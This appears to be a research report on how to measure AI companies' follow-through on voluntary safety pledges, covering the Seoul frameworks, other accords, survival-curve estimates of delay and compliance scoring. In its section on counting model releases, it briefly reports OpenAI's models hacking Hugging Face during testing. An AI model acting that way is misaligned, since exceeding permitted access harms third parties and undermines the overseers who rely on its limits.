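| The Midas Project, February 2025 | 16 | Every component fulfilled in public | 6 did, 10 did not |
| METR, March 2025 | 20 | A published framework for severe risks | 12 had one |
| METR, December 2025 | 20 | The same, with partial documents listed apart | 12 had one, 2 had something else, 6 had nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 | A published framework | 12 had one, 8 did not |

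The two groups disagree mostly because they measured different things. METR recorded whether a framework existed and warned that listing a document doesn't endorse its contents. The Midas Project also graded the contents. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. METR also lists six original signatories without a proper framework, counting IBM and Samsung, so an F may only have meant that a company had published nothing suitable. The other four companies that failed had frameworks that The Midas Project considered incomplete.

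METR counted six companies without a framework, while Zhang and colleagues counted eight. The difference is IBM and Samsung, which METR put in a separate category because each had published a related document. The stricter count seems better, because the companies promised a framework about severe risks, and an account of existing governance practices doesn't fulfill that promise.

METR's March 2025 report allows a rough check of the stricter count because it also recorded what each framework contained. The Seoul text calls for risk thresholds and for a willingness to halt both development and deployment. Six of the original signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had all three elements. The Midas Project also passed six companies, but they can't be the same six, because it failed Meta. Since trackers with identical totals can disagree about individual companies,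 a dataset should record a result for each company instead of copying the totals.

All of these groups appointed themselves. Neither the UK nor the Republic of Korea government gave anyone the job of checking. The official page for the commitments shows only one update since it was published, when the two governments added the four late signatories.

### Promises to explain changes

The Seoul signatories accepted that their approaches might change, and promised to explain any changes and the reasons for them in public updates. This promise has no deadline and lasts as long as the framework does.

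*Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of company frameworks to find changes that the companies didn't disclose. In one case, a commitment about deleting model weights disappeared when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments as a group, but it didn't mention this one.

Under an earlier text, Anthropic's security checks were expected to include independent validation of its risk assessments, an audit of a sample of its controls, and regular attacks by well-known outside experts. A later companion document says only that controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic might still do everything on the earlier list, but an outsider could no longer hold it to the details.

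Whether such changes break the Seoul promise depends on how specific an explanation has to be. A general announcement probably satisfies the wording, but it does little to help outsiders follow what the company had promised, which was the purpose.

### Testing by governments before release

At the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* mentioned that promise six months later. The promise has no calendar date, but each new model's release date serves as a deadline.

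This should produce unusually good data, since a company that releases several models a year gives an analyst several cases, but outsiders learn about a test only if the company or the testers mention it. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK's testing institute. When journalists asked whether it had done the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, Google didn't answer the question, so a dataset would have to leave that entry blank.

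The UK government also gathered links to seven companies' safety policies around the time of the summit. Inflection was one of the seven, so it was able to produce a policy document in 2023, but METR doesn't count anything from Inflection as a framework of the kind promised in Seoul.

### Google's late model card

There was also a clearer dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, which should have reported the model's tests. Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct the same year, and again in Seoul.

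Google released the model in late March 2025. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that it still had no model card on 9 April. A Google spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release, and repeated a week-old statement that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

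None of the three pledges sets a deadline for publishing a report after a release, so Google did not strictly miss one. Google's defence is also relevant, since testing protects people more than a document does. But a card published three weeks after release is of little use to someone deciding on release day whether to trust the model, and until it appeared, outsiders had only Google's word about the tests.

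Google wasn't alone. According to Nolan and Kahn, OpenAI published the model card for its Deep Research product weeks after launch, and critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. The time from release to model card would be one of the easiest lags to track, because both dates are normally public and every major model adds another observation.

### Hiroshima and New Delhi

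The G7's code of conduct came out of its Hiroshima process in October 2023 and contains 11 commitments. According to Wang and colleagues, companies didn't sign it the way they signed the White House pledge, which makes it harder to say who has promised what. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025, more than 15 months later. Participating companies answer a common set of questions, which makes their reports easier to compare than separate blog posts, but the answers are still self-reported.

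At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, companies promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models better in more languages. It is fairly easy to tell when a company has kept the data promise, because the data is either published or not, but better testing has no obvious point of completion.

### The Munich election accord

Technology companies signed the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) on 16 February 2024. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported 20 signatories at the launch, and the number later rose to 27. The companies made eight commitments, including to detect and respond to deceptive election content and to be open with the public about their policies.

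A year later the Brennan Center reviewed what the companies had said about their progress. They had been given three chances to report:

- In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to ask what they had done. About 85% provided some information.
- In September 2024 the accord's own website published progress updates. Fewer than half of the companies supplied one.
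- In December 2024 the Brennan Center asked all 27 for more information. Twelve (44%) replied.

Across the three, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. This figure doesn't measure compliance, because the reviewers accepted what companies told them without verifying it. They also marked commitments as not applicable where they made no sense for a company, such as Arm, which designs computer chips. Some replies contained little detail. X said that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't describe how they detect it. Google gave more detail, including a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund.

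Safeguards for the 2024 elections were useful only if they were in place before people voted, but the accord did not set that deadline. Many of the countries it covered had already held their elections when the first progress updates came out in September. The Brennan Center published its review 100 days after the US election.

### Which features go with follow-through?

People who design pledges can add a date, name a document that the company must publish, or appoint somebody to check. The table shows which of these the main pledges had.

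| Pledge | Date | Named document | Appointed checker | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | None | Reports on new models | None | Public evidence for 53% of indicators after 17 months |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Each model's release | None | Government testers | Google confirmed earlier tests but not those of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Munich, February 2024 | None | None | None | Companies' reports addressed 66% of commitments |
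| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 February 2025 | Safety framework | None | 10 of 16 original signatories published by March 2025 |

The last column can't rank the pledges, because each entry measures something different. Comparisons within a single pledge are more useful.

Of the ways to get companies to keep their safety pledges, setting a deadline has the best evidence. The frameworks that companies published around the Paris summit are hard to explain without one. But the deadline had no visible effect on six of the 16 companies, and none of the governments involved penalised them. Deadlines seem to work on companies that already intend to comply and need a reason to finish.

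**A named document** also seems to make a pledge more likely to be kept. Under the White House pledge, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities and 15 reported inappropriate uses, but only one showed it had a programme against insider threats. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because Wang and colleagues looked only for published evidence, and keeping a promise to publish always produces some. Companies also like to describe what their products can do.

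A pledge to publish a specific document isn't enough if the company can put almost anything in it. The signatories met the deadline for publishing their frameworks after the Seoul summit, but *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 12 of these frameworks and found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them.

**A body that checks compliance** is the feature with the least evidence, because these pledges hardly ever had one. There is a hint in the Munich replies, where nearly twice as many companies answered Senator Warner as answered a non-profit. Warner could embarrass them in Congress and had some influence over future laws, which probably helped. But he also asked first, before the US election, and by December some companies may have felt they had answered enough questions. A reply doesn't show that a company has a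 working safeguard.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses governance on six dimensions and rates AI companies' voluntary commitments as failing on four and strained on the other two. It points out that companies revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one company lowers its standards, its rivals have a reason to follow. An outside checker would make it harder for a company to lower its standards unnoticed, though the pressure to do so would remain.

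Adding all three features has a drawback, because a company that faces a firm date and an inspector may refuse to sign or insist on promising less. Vague wording probably helped the White House get 16 signatures. Whether a stricter pledge with fewer signatories would do more good depends on which companies drop out, and those most likely to refuse may be the ones that most need checking.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, listing what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it. They also want commitments tailored to each company's business, so that no company gets credit or blame for one that doesn't apply to it. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches its pledges to its actions, though the researchers stress that this doesn't prove it has met them.

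The Brennan Center proposes that signatories pay into a common fund for audits and that independent experts supervise the auditors. This would be stronger than the White House accord of 2026, under which each company hires its own auditors.

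## How can the lag be estimated when many measures are unfinished or withdrawn?

Averaging only the finished measures makes delays look too short, because the slowest measures are the most likely to be unfinished. This method will always make recent measures look quick. For example, if an analyst averages the lags of the White House signatories that have hired an auditor by 31 December 2026, the result can't exceed 93 days, however slow the other companies turn out to be, because the pledge is only 93 days old on that date.

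Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still healthy. Their standard solution uses the minimum known lag for each unfinished, or "censored", case. For example, a pledge still open 18 months after it was announced is recorded as having a lag of more than 18 months.

### Ten invented pledges

In a hypothetical example, ten companies make the same pledge on the same day. Five keep it, in months 2, 5, 8, 8 and 9. Two withdraw it, in months 6 and 10. The other three still haven't kept it when the data end at month 18.

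The five kept pledges took 6.4 months on average, but that average excludes half the companies. Even if the three late companies had all finished when the data ended, the average for the eight pledges that nobody withdrew would be about 10.8 months.

A survival curve uses every case. It plots the share of pledges still waiting against the time since the announcement, starting at 100% and dropping each time a company keeps one. The usual way to calculate it is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which *Inverse probability of treatment-weighted competing risks analysis*, a paper on the after-effects of prostate cancer treatment, defines as a product:

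share still waiting = (1 − d/n) multiplied across all completion dates so far

Here d is the number of pledges that companies keep on a given date, and n is the number still pending just before that date. A censored pledge counts in n for as long as the analyst can follow it, and removing it after that does not lower the curve. The table treats the two withdrawals as censored.

| Month | Still waiting (n) | Kept (d) | Withdrawn | Calculation | Share still waiting |
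|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 9/10 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 × 8/9 | 80% |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 | no change | 80% |
| 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 × 5/7 | 57% |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 × 4/5 | 46% |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 | no change | 46% |
| 18 | 3 | 0 | 0 | data end | 46% |

The curve drops below 50% in month 9, so the median lag is 9 months. By month 18, an estimated 54% of pledges have been kept. We can't calculate the average lag because nobody knows how long the last three pledges will take. If the curve had stayed above 50%, we couldn't calculate the median either, and would have to report it as "more than 18 months".

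### When withdrawal is a rival outcome

Five of the ten companies kept the pledge, or 50%, but the estimate is 54%. The difference comes from the pledge withdrawn in month 6. By censoring it, the analyst assumes that it was as likely to be kept as the seven pledges still pending, three of which were later kept. This adds three-sevenths of a pledge to the five that were kept, or about four percentage points. Censoring the pledge withdrawn in month 10 doesn't change the estimate, because no company kept a pledge after that.

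The alternative is to treat withdrawal as a rival outcome, or "competing risk", because a company can't keep a pledge it has withdrawn. By month 18, 50% of the pledges are kept, 20% withdrawn and 30% open. Statisticians call the running total for each outcome its cumulative incidence. The analyst can find it here just by counting, having followed every company for the full 18 months. If some pledges are newer than others, the analyst multiplies d/n on each completion date by the share of pledges still open just before it, then adds up the results.

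According to *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, which uses COVID-19 deaths as its example, the two methods give identical results unless there are competing outcomes, in which case the Kaplan-Meier method overestimates how often the event of interest happens.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a new pledge should use the 50%, since companies can withdraw. The 54% estimates what would happen if they couldn't. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, a paper on dialysis patients, describes this as an "ideal world" without the other types of event. A legislator who wants to turn a pledge into a law might want the 54%, but it is right only if the withdrawn pledges were otherwise like the rest. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls this assumption of independence "untestable and unjustifiable". It is especially doubtful for company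 pledges, because a company is more likely to drop a promise that it is finding hard to keep.

A researcher may instead want to know how long pledges stay unresolved. The median is 8 months if a pledge counts as resolved when a company either keeps or withdraws it. Companies haven't kept 50% of pledges, but that figure includes the 20% they withdrew, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole 50% as open. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns against the equivalent mistake with patients.

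The reason for a withdrawal can help an analyst decide how to treat it. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, all its unfinished tasks ended on one day because of an election, not because particular tasks had proved difficult, so censoring them is reasonable in a study of how fast agencies work. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally as it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold, so censoring that promise would be much less reasonable. Canada's lapsed AI bill falls in between. The end of a parliamentary session stops every unfinished government bill, but slow bills are more likely to be among them.

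### A rough curve for the Seoul signatories

The publication dates of the Seoul frameworks are just complete enough to draw a rough curve. The lag is measured from 21 May 2024, when three of the 16 original signatories already had a framework and the other 13 still had to publish one.

Naver published its framework in 2024, but the month is uncertain. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks that September, and Naver wasn't one of them. Naver may have published later in the year, or the paper may have missed or excluded its framework. Five more companies published frameworks in February 2025, and xAI also published its draft that month.

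If xAI's draft counts, the share of the 13 companies still without a framework fell to 92% with Naver's framework and to 46% by the end of February 2025, which puts the median lag at about nine months. The share was still 46% in December 2025, at least 559 days after the pledge. None of the 13 is known to have formally withdrawn, so the estimate does not have to account for withdrawals.

If xAI's draft doesn't count and only its full framework does, 54% of the companies still had no framework at the end of February, and the median lag runs until the day xAI published the full version. The Future of Life Institute (2025) dates that to 20 August 2025, which makes the median 456 days, or about 15 months. Whether one company's draft counts therefore changes the median by six months. Including the three companies that already had frameworks, with a lag of zero, would put the median in February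 under either rule, but the median would no longer describe only companies that had work left to do.

Thirteen companies are also too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of similar companies, a standard 95% interval for the share that publishes by December 2025 would run from about 25% to 81%. They weren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. Several dates are known only to the month, so they can't show which companies met the 10 February deadline.

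For the four companies that signed on 7 February 2025, the lag should start on that date. Counting from the summit would add 262 days from before they signed.

### Choosing what to count

No formula can correct for a badly chosen list of measures. Analysts who collect measures from news reports will mostly find famous ones. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) has a similar problem with AI accidents. It narrows 1,123 relevant incidents from a public database to 480, and describes the result as a sample of publicly visible failures, not a complete census. With safety measures, the bias could make the estimated lag too long or too short. Reporters like to cover broken promises, but they also write mostly about large companies, which have more staff available to keep their promises.

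An analyst who starts from finished measures and works backwards will miss the unfinished ones. The best protection is to fix the list of measures on the day of the announcement, before anyone knows how they will turn out. The list can include every signatory of a pledge, or every "shall" in an executive order, as Lawrence and colleagues did.

Each duty in a law should have its own row, because one law can contain many. A US waste law from 1984, for example, set at least 44 deadlines for the Environmental Protection Agency (Mastrodimos, 2023). Rows from the same law aren't independent evidence, since one budget cut or amendment can delay them all. The Digital Omnibus postponed a group of EU duties for high-risk systems together. An analyst should group the rows by law when calculating uncertainty, and check whether a single long law accounts for the result.

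The opposite mistake is to study a single step and draw conclusions about the whole process. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) criticises AI governance research for mostly examining one kind of output or one stage of implementation. It gives the example of a person claiming benefits, whose chance of redress may depend simultaneously on a governor's office, an advisory council, a legislative committee and an agency's budget.

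#### Commitments that are not yet due

A conditional commitment can't be late before its trigger occurs, so it should count toward n only after that. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached. Any complete dataset of signatories' frameworks will therefore include conditional commitments that aren't due yet, and these belong in a separate group.

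Sometimes an analyst can't even tell when the lag began, because the company didn't define in measurable terms the level of risk that triggers the measure. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that all 12 companies it assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" with no measurable condition attached.

### Pages and promises that change

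Companies can edit web pages without leaving a date. METR's list of published frameworks has fields for the dates of publication and last update, but they are blank in a copy from December 2025. Even a dated document can mix information from different times. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* is dated December 2025, yet one of its footnotes mentions a policy that Anthropic released in February 2026. Another footnote names six Seoul signatories that had published nothing, but it is unclear whether this was as of December or February. The safe choice is to censor the six companies in December 2025.

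If an exact date is missing, the analyst can record the earliest and latest possible dates, then run the calculation with each. METR (2025) listed all twelve frameworks, including xAI's draft, in March 2025, so none can have first appeared after that month. Copies saved at regular intervals narrow the range further.

Two recent rules should help analysts date changes. METR quotes the EU code as requiring a changelog with a version number, a date and an explanation for every update. California's SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish and justify a material change to their framework, so an analyst using only the publication date could record the change up to a month late.

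Frequent revisions also raise the question of whether a revised measure is still the same one. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026. A workable test is to ask whether a company that does everything in the new text would also satisfy the old one:

- If it would, the original clock keeps running, and any added duty gets a new row.
- If it wouldn't, the old measure ends as withdrawn, and the weaker version starts a new row.

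xAI's framework shows why this matters. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds, and the August version removed them. In between, xAI released Grok 4, whose cyber capabilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. An analyst who simply records the August text as the completed version of the draft would miss the fact that some of its contents had disappeared. The thresholds should count as withdrawn, even though the promise to publish a full framework was eventually kept.

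### Counting model releases instead of days

Another way to measure the lag is to count how many models covered by the promised measure a company releases between the announcement and the milestone. For example, xAI took about six months to replace its draft, and it released at least one major model in that time.

Counting the lag in model releases instead of months comes closer to measuring how many products people used without the promised protection. Suppose two companies each take six months to adopt a new safety test. If one releases a model every two months and the other releases one a year, the first may release three models without the test while the second releases none.

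Counting only releases of models that the measure should have covered can make a large difference to the lag. Anthropic took 219 days to go from its plan for ASL-3 safeguards to activating them. During that period it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the lower ASL-2 standard. If Anthropic was right that the model didn't require ASL-3 safeguards, that release doesn't count and the lag was zero releases.

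Releases are harder to count than days. A small update and a new generation each count as one release, and companies decide what to call a release. Google, for example, said its updated Deep Think ran on an existing model. Companies also use models internally for months before selling them. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during testing, so a count of public releases would have recorded no exposure. Calendar time is still necessary for laws and deadlines, and for comparing companies that release models at different rates. Reporting both units takes little extra work, since release dates are usually public.

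### Late EU directives

Political scientists have studied lags in ordinary government for decades, with far more cases than exist for AI. An EU directive sets a goal and a deadline, and each member state then has to write it into national law, or "transpose" it. In *Troubles with Transposition*, König and Luetgert (2008) followed 1,592 directives in 15 member states from 1986 to 2002.

König and Luetgert could classify 17,112 cases, each one directive in one country. In 2,740 (16%), the country had reported no national measure by November 2004. In another 6,626 (39%), it had reported at least one measure after the deadline. The true share of late measures is probably higher, because a measure counted as late only if it came in a later calendar year than its deadline, so a country could miss a January deadline by 11 months and still count as on time.

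States were more likely to report nothing when governments had disagreed over the directive during EU negotiations. Delays tended to be longer when directives were complex, when states relied more on parliamentary legislation, and when states were federal.

Their country comparison also shows why follow-up time matters. They praise Sweden and Finland for having only 97 and 63 unreported directives, compared with 279 for Germany. But Sweden and Finland joined the EU in 1995, so they had 722 directives to transpose while Germany had 1,591. Sweden left 13% of its directives unreported, which is about average and twice Spain's 7%. Even these percentages aren't quite fair to Sweden, which had less time to report its directives because they were newer on average.

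König and Luetgert sorted countries' responses to directives into categories such as "on time", "late", "mixed" and "nothing reported". They decided against survival curves because there is no official date on which a country finishes transposing a directive. Austria reported 92 national measures for a single directive, and a curve would have required them to choose one of these as the finish. Such categories would also suit AI commitments with no clear endpoint, such as "strengthen security".

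Grouping all late cases together loses information too. Kaeding (2008), in *Lost in Translation or Full Steam Ahead*, found problems with almost 70% of national legal instruments for EU transport directives. The paper supports separating short delays from long ones. Other researchers have applied survival methods to directives, and some have treated full, partial and incorrect transposition as competing outcomes. This approach could work well for safety frameworks, because a company may publish one that covers only part of what it promised.

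The closest match in AI policy is the duty of the EU's 27 member states to name the authorities that will enforce the AI Act. All of them had the same deadline and had to notify the Commission, so an analyst could plot the share that had done so over time. Company pledges fit less well because companies choose whether to sign, nobody requires them to report completion, and 13 companies are too few for a statistical model that weighs a dozen possible causes of delay.

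### Missed deadlines in the United States

US agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines for writing regulations between 1995 and 2014, according to the R Street Institute's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015). The think tank estimates that agencies met fewer than half of the deadlines set by Congress, but almost 80% of those set by courts. It blames unrealistic dates and the lack of consequences for missing them.

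Court enforcement may not fully explain the gap, because a court may set its date after an agency has already spent years on a rule, when the remaining work is easier to estimate. A success rate also doesn't measure how long the delays were, since a rule that is one day late counts the same as one that never appears.

Comparing rules with and without deadlines is also difficult, because Congress doesn't assign deadlines at random. In *Deadlines in administrative law*, Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell found that deadlines tend to fall on more important rules and speed agencies up only modestly. Agencies facing a deadline also used procedural shortcuts more often. Companies that rushed out drafts before the Paris summit may have responded to their deadline similarly.

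Yackee and Yackee (2016) found that agencies issued binding rules in response to only a minority of the authorisations that laws gave them. Political scientists who extended this data drew survival curves for 348 laws that gave the US Department of the Interior power to make rules between 1950 and 1987. About half of the laws that said the department "must" or "shall" write a rule produced a draft within a year, compared with less than a fifth of those that only said it "may". After four years, the shares had risen to just 60% and about 25%. Most of these drafts came early, and the curves then flattened, much as the Seoul curve did after February 2025.

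This method should transfer to safety frameworks fairly easily, because an analyst can sort each commitment by whether it says the company "will" or "may" act. Most of the 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. But the size of the difference may not transfer, because people can sue an agency that ignores a "must", while a company that ignores its own "will" risks a penalty only where a law such as SB 53 makes the promise enforceable.

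## How should compliance be scored when announcement and effect differ?

If a company keeps a promise in form but not in effect, the scorer should record form and effect separately, because a single number can't show both. Most existing scores don't do this. Some grade what companies have written, others grade what they have published, and even those that try to grade conduct depend heavily on public statements.

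Reasonable scoring rules could give the company in this invented example anything from 0% to 100%. A company with three AI models promises an outside audit of its models' safety controls by 31 December. It hires the auditor on 20 December. The auditor delivers a report on 15 June, 166 days after the deadline, covering only one model. The company publishes a short summary and doesn't say whether it changed anything as a result.

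### What the existing scores grade

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scores the text of 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets one of seven marks between 0% and 100%. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so the median company could triple its score by adopting commitments that its rivals have already published.

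The researchers read only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers. An earlier edition counted all public documents, which favoured companies that publish a lot. The narrower approach is fairer, but it can't measure what companies actually do. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company can also score well for promising an outside audit even if it picks an auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to find problems.

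The Future of Life Institute's index scores companies on a mix of policy text, disclosure and conduct. For the Summer 2026 edition, staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts used it to give letter grades in six areas. The experts graded only areas they knew well and decided how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades. Anthropic ranked first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0), and Mistral ranked last with an F (0.33).

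Some of the six areas come closer to measuring conduct than others. The grade for safety frameworks is based mostly on their text, while the grade for current harms uses outside researchers' benchmark results and records of real incidents. The institute didn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough to compare. It also says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

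These two scores can give very different impressions of the same company. The institute used SaferAI's four categories for grading frameworks and some of SaferAI's evidence, yet its experts gave Anthropic's framework a B- while SaferAI gave it 34%. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version, before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, but the rewrite weakened some promises, so it doesn't obviously explain the higher grade. The scores more likely differ because SaferAI measures companies against industries with decades of safety practice. On that scale, 34% is the best result in a young industry, though a reader who saw only the number might think it very poor.

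The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out a way of grading conduct. The G7 Research Group, at the University of Toronto, has used this approach since 1996 to score how well governments keep their summit promises. A government gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for work in progress and −1 for failure, usually over the year until the next summit. The group sometimes converts the average into a percentage:

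percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

Kirton, the group's director, gives a long-run average of +0.49 for the G7 countries, Russia and the EU, which converts to 74.5%. The percentage is easy to misread because a government that has started work on every promise and finished none gets 50%, the same as one that keeps half its promises and ignores the rest.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, grades organisations on disclosure. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), researchers reviewed more than 150 documents to see how openly 13 organisations report what happens after they release a model. The report covers four practices: sharing data on how people use the models, supporting research on their effects on society, reporting incidents, and sharing user feedback. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation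 model impacts released*, notes that the researchers split these into 19 smaller activities.

The ratings group companies into the leaders in each practice and "the rest of the field", so they can't show whether a particular company kept its word. The leaders made "significant" progress on usage data and "moderate" progress on the other three practices. For the rest of the field, the report's web page rates progress on usage data as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. Anyone copying these ratings into a dataset should check the full report first.

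### The audit case under each rule

The table applies these methods to the invented company, on the assumption that its promise appears in its safety framework and that someone has adapted the G7 scale to companies.

| Rule | What it grades | Score on 31 December | Score on 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the company hired an outside auditor? | One step | 100% | 100% |
| Did an auditor cover every model by the deadline? | The whole promise | 0% | 0% |
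| Share of models audited | Conduct | 0% | 33% |
| G7 scale | Conduct | 0, which converts to 50% | 0, which converts to 50% |
| SaferAI | Text | Perhaps 25% | Perhaps 25% |
| Future of Life Institute | Text, disclosure and conduct | Part of a wider grade | Part of a wider grade |
| Partnership on AI | Disclosure | No score | No score |

The first two rows are yes-or-no indicators like those Wang and colleagues used for the White House pledge. They show that a scorer can move the result from one extreme to the other just by choosing the question.

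On the G7 scale, the company gets a 0 in December because the work has started, and again in June because the auditor has covered only one of three models. The scale is too coarse to reflect the report that arrived in between. SaferAI's score doesn't change either, since it depends on the written promise. Its 25% mark is for a commitment with limited detail, and the company would keep that mark even if the audit never took place.

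The Future of Life Institute's result depends partly on when it stops collecting evidence, which was 3 June for the 2026 index. With the same cut-off, the audit report would arrive 12 days too late, so the experts would see only that the company had hired someone. Partnership on AI wouldn't score the case, because an audit of safety controls isn't one of its four practices.

### Compliance and effectiveness

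None of these rules measures whether the audit made the models safer. Scholars of international relations have a similar problem with treaties, and they distinguish compliance (a country does what the treaty requires) from effectiveness (the treaty reduces the problem it was written for). *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the International Whaling Convention, where members kept fully to their quotas but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

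Chayes and Chayes still think compliance is worth studying. They assume that countries generally try to keep their treaties, though they acknowledge that nobody can prove or disprove this with statistics. They attribute most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that change takes, rather than to bad faith. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half had fully met its requirement to report their use of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't produce the data without technical help, so punishing them would have achieved little.

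Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but doubt that it means much, because countries mostly choose to sign treaties they will find easy to keep. The paper compares these countries to school orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsals. A school board member counts the mistakes at their concerts, finds no more than at schools with full budgets, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

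The school board member should have measured how hard the music was. Downs and his co-authors call the equivalent for treaties "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because countries gain more by cheating on them. In their model of two countries cutting tariffs, the threat of a two-period punishment is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't protect a cut of more than about 37%.

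Their historical evidence supports the same conclusion, though it consists of selected cases. The SALT II arms treaty limited missiles but would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The much more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty, from the 1920s, had the most compliance problems of any arms treaty. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced.

Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, so the treaty may mainly have recorded what they were already willing to do. Chayes and Chayes instead see the protocol as one step in a series. A 1985 convention contained no substantive duties, the 1987 protocol required a 50% cut by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to a complete phase-out. If they are right, a scorer who dismissed the 1985 convention as too easy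 would have missed how useful it was.

So far, the argument by Downs and colleagues fits AI companies better than the explanation based on capacity. A company can write its own promises, while a country has to negotiate with others that may want more from it. Several companies have also weakened important promises over time, whereas the ozone treaties became stricter. But the capacity explanation fits some cases well. Anthropic, for instance, lacks a quick test that could settle how dangerous its models are in biology, and the threat of a fine wouldn't produce one.

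Compliance scores can mislead. Suppose two companies each test new models for nine days before release. The first promises ten days and does ten, while the second promises 30 and does 20. The first has kept its promise in full and added one day of testing. The second has added 11 days, or 52% of the 21 extra days it promised. A ranking by compliance would still put the first company well ahead.

### Does silence count as failure?

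The Global Governance Program tells its scorers to give −1 if they have searched everywhere and found nothing, and to list the sources they tried. This puts pressure on governments to publish. It works less well for AI companies, which may have a good reason to keep quiet about their security, or may not have the information. Pratt and Tanjaya note in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* that companies have more trouble finding out how people use their models when the models are open, meaning anyone can download and run them.

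Other fields keep missing evidence separate from failure. HIV Policy Lab's *Codebook*, which scores countries' adoption of HIV policies, has separate categories for "not adopted" and "data not available". The Political Terror Scale's *Coding SVS*, a measure of abuses within societies, has coders add an asterisk to a score when they seriously doubt the data, and record only the asterisk in extreme cases.

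Experts with the same evidence can disagree about how to interpret a company's silence. When the Future of Life Institute's experts graded how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. The institute gave all three an F for governance.

The fairest rule is to count silence as failure only when the company promised to publish something. Otherwise the entry should be "unknown", and any average should be given as a range, from the result if every unknown is a failure to the result if every unknown is a success. This rule rewards secrecy, but scorers can reduce the problem by asking the company directly and recording "declined to answer" if it doesn't reply.

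### How should vague promises be scored?

G7 scorers mostly leave out vague promises. They count a statement as a commitment only if it is specific enough to measure, which rules out goals like "peace" or "prosperity" on their own and verbs like "welcome" and "urge". This makes scoring easier, but a government that makes ten vague promises and one precise one is judged only on the precise one. SaferAI includes vague promises but marks them down, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

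SaferAI's approach seems better for frameworks because it exposes the vagueness. But it can give a lower score to a company that says "may" and means it than to one that says "will" and doesn't follow through. A score based on a framework's text therefore needs to be paired with a record of what the company did.

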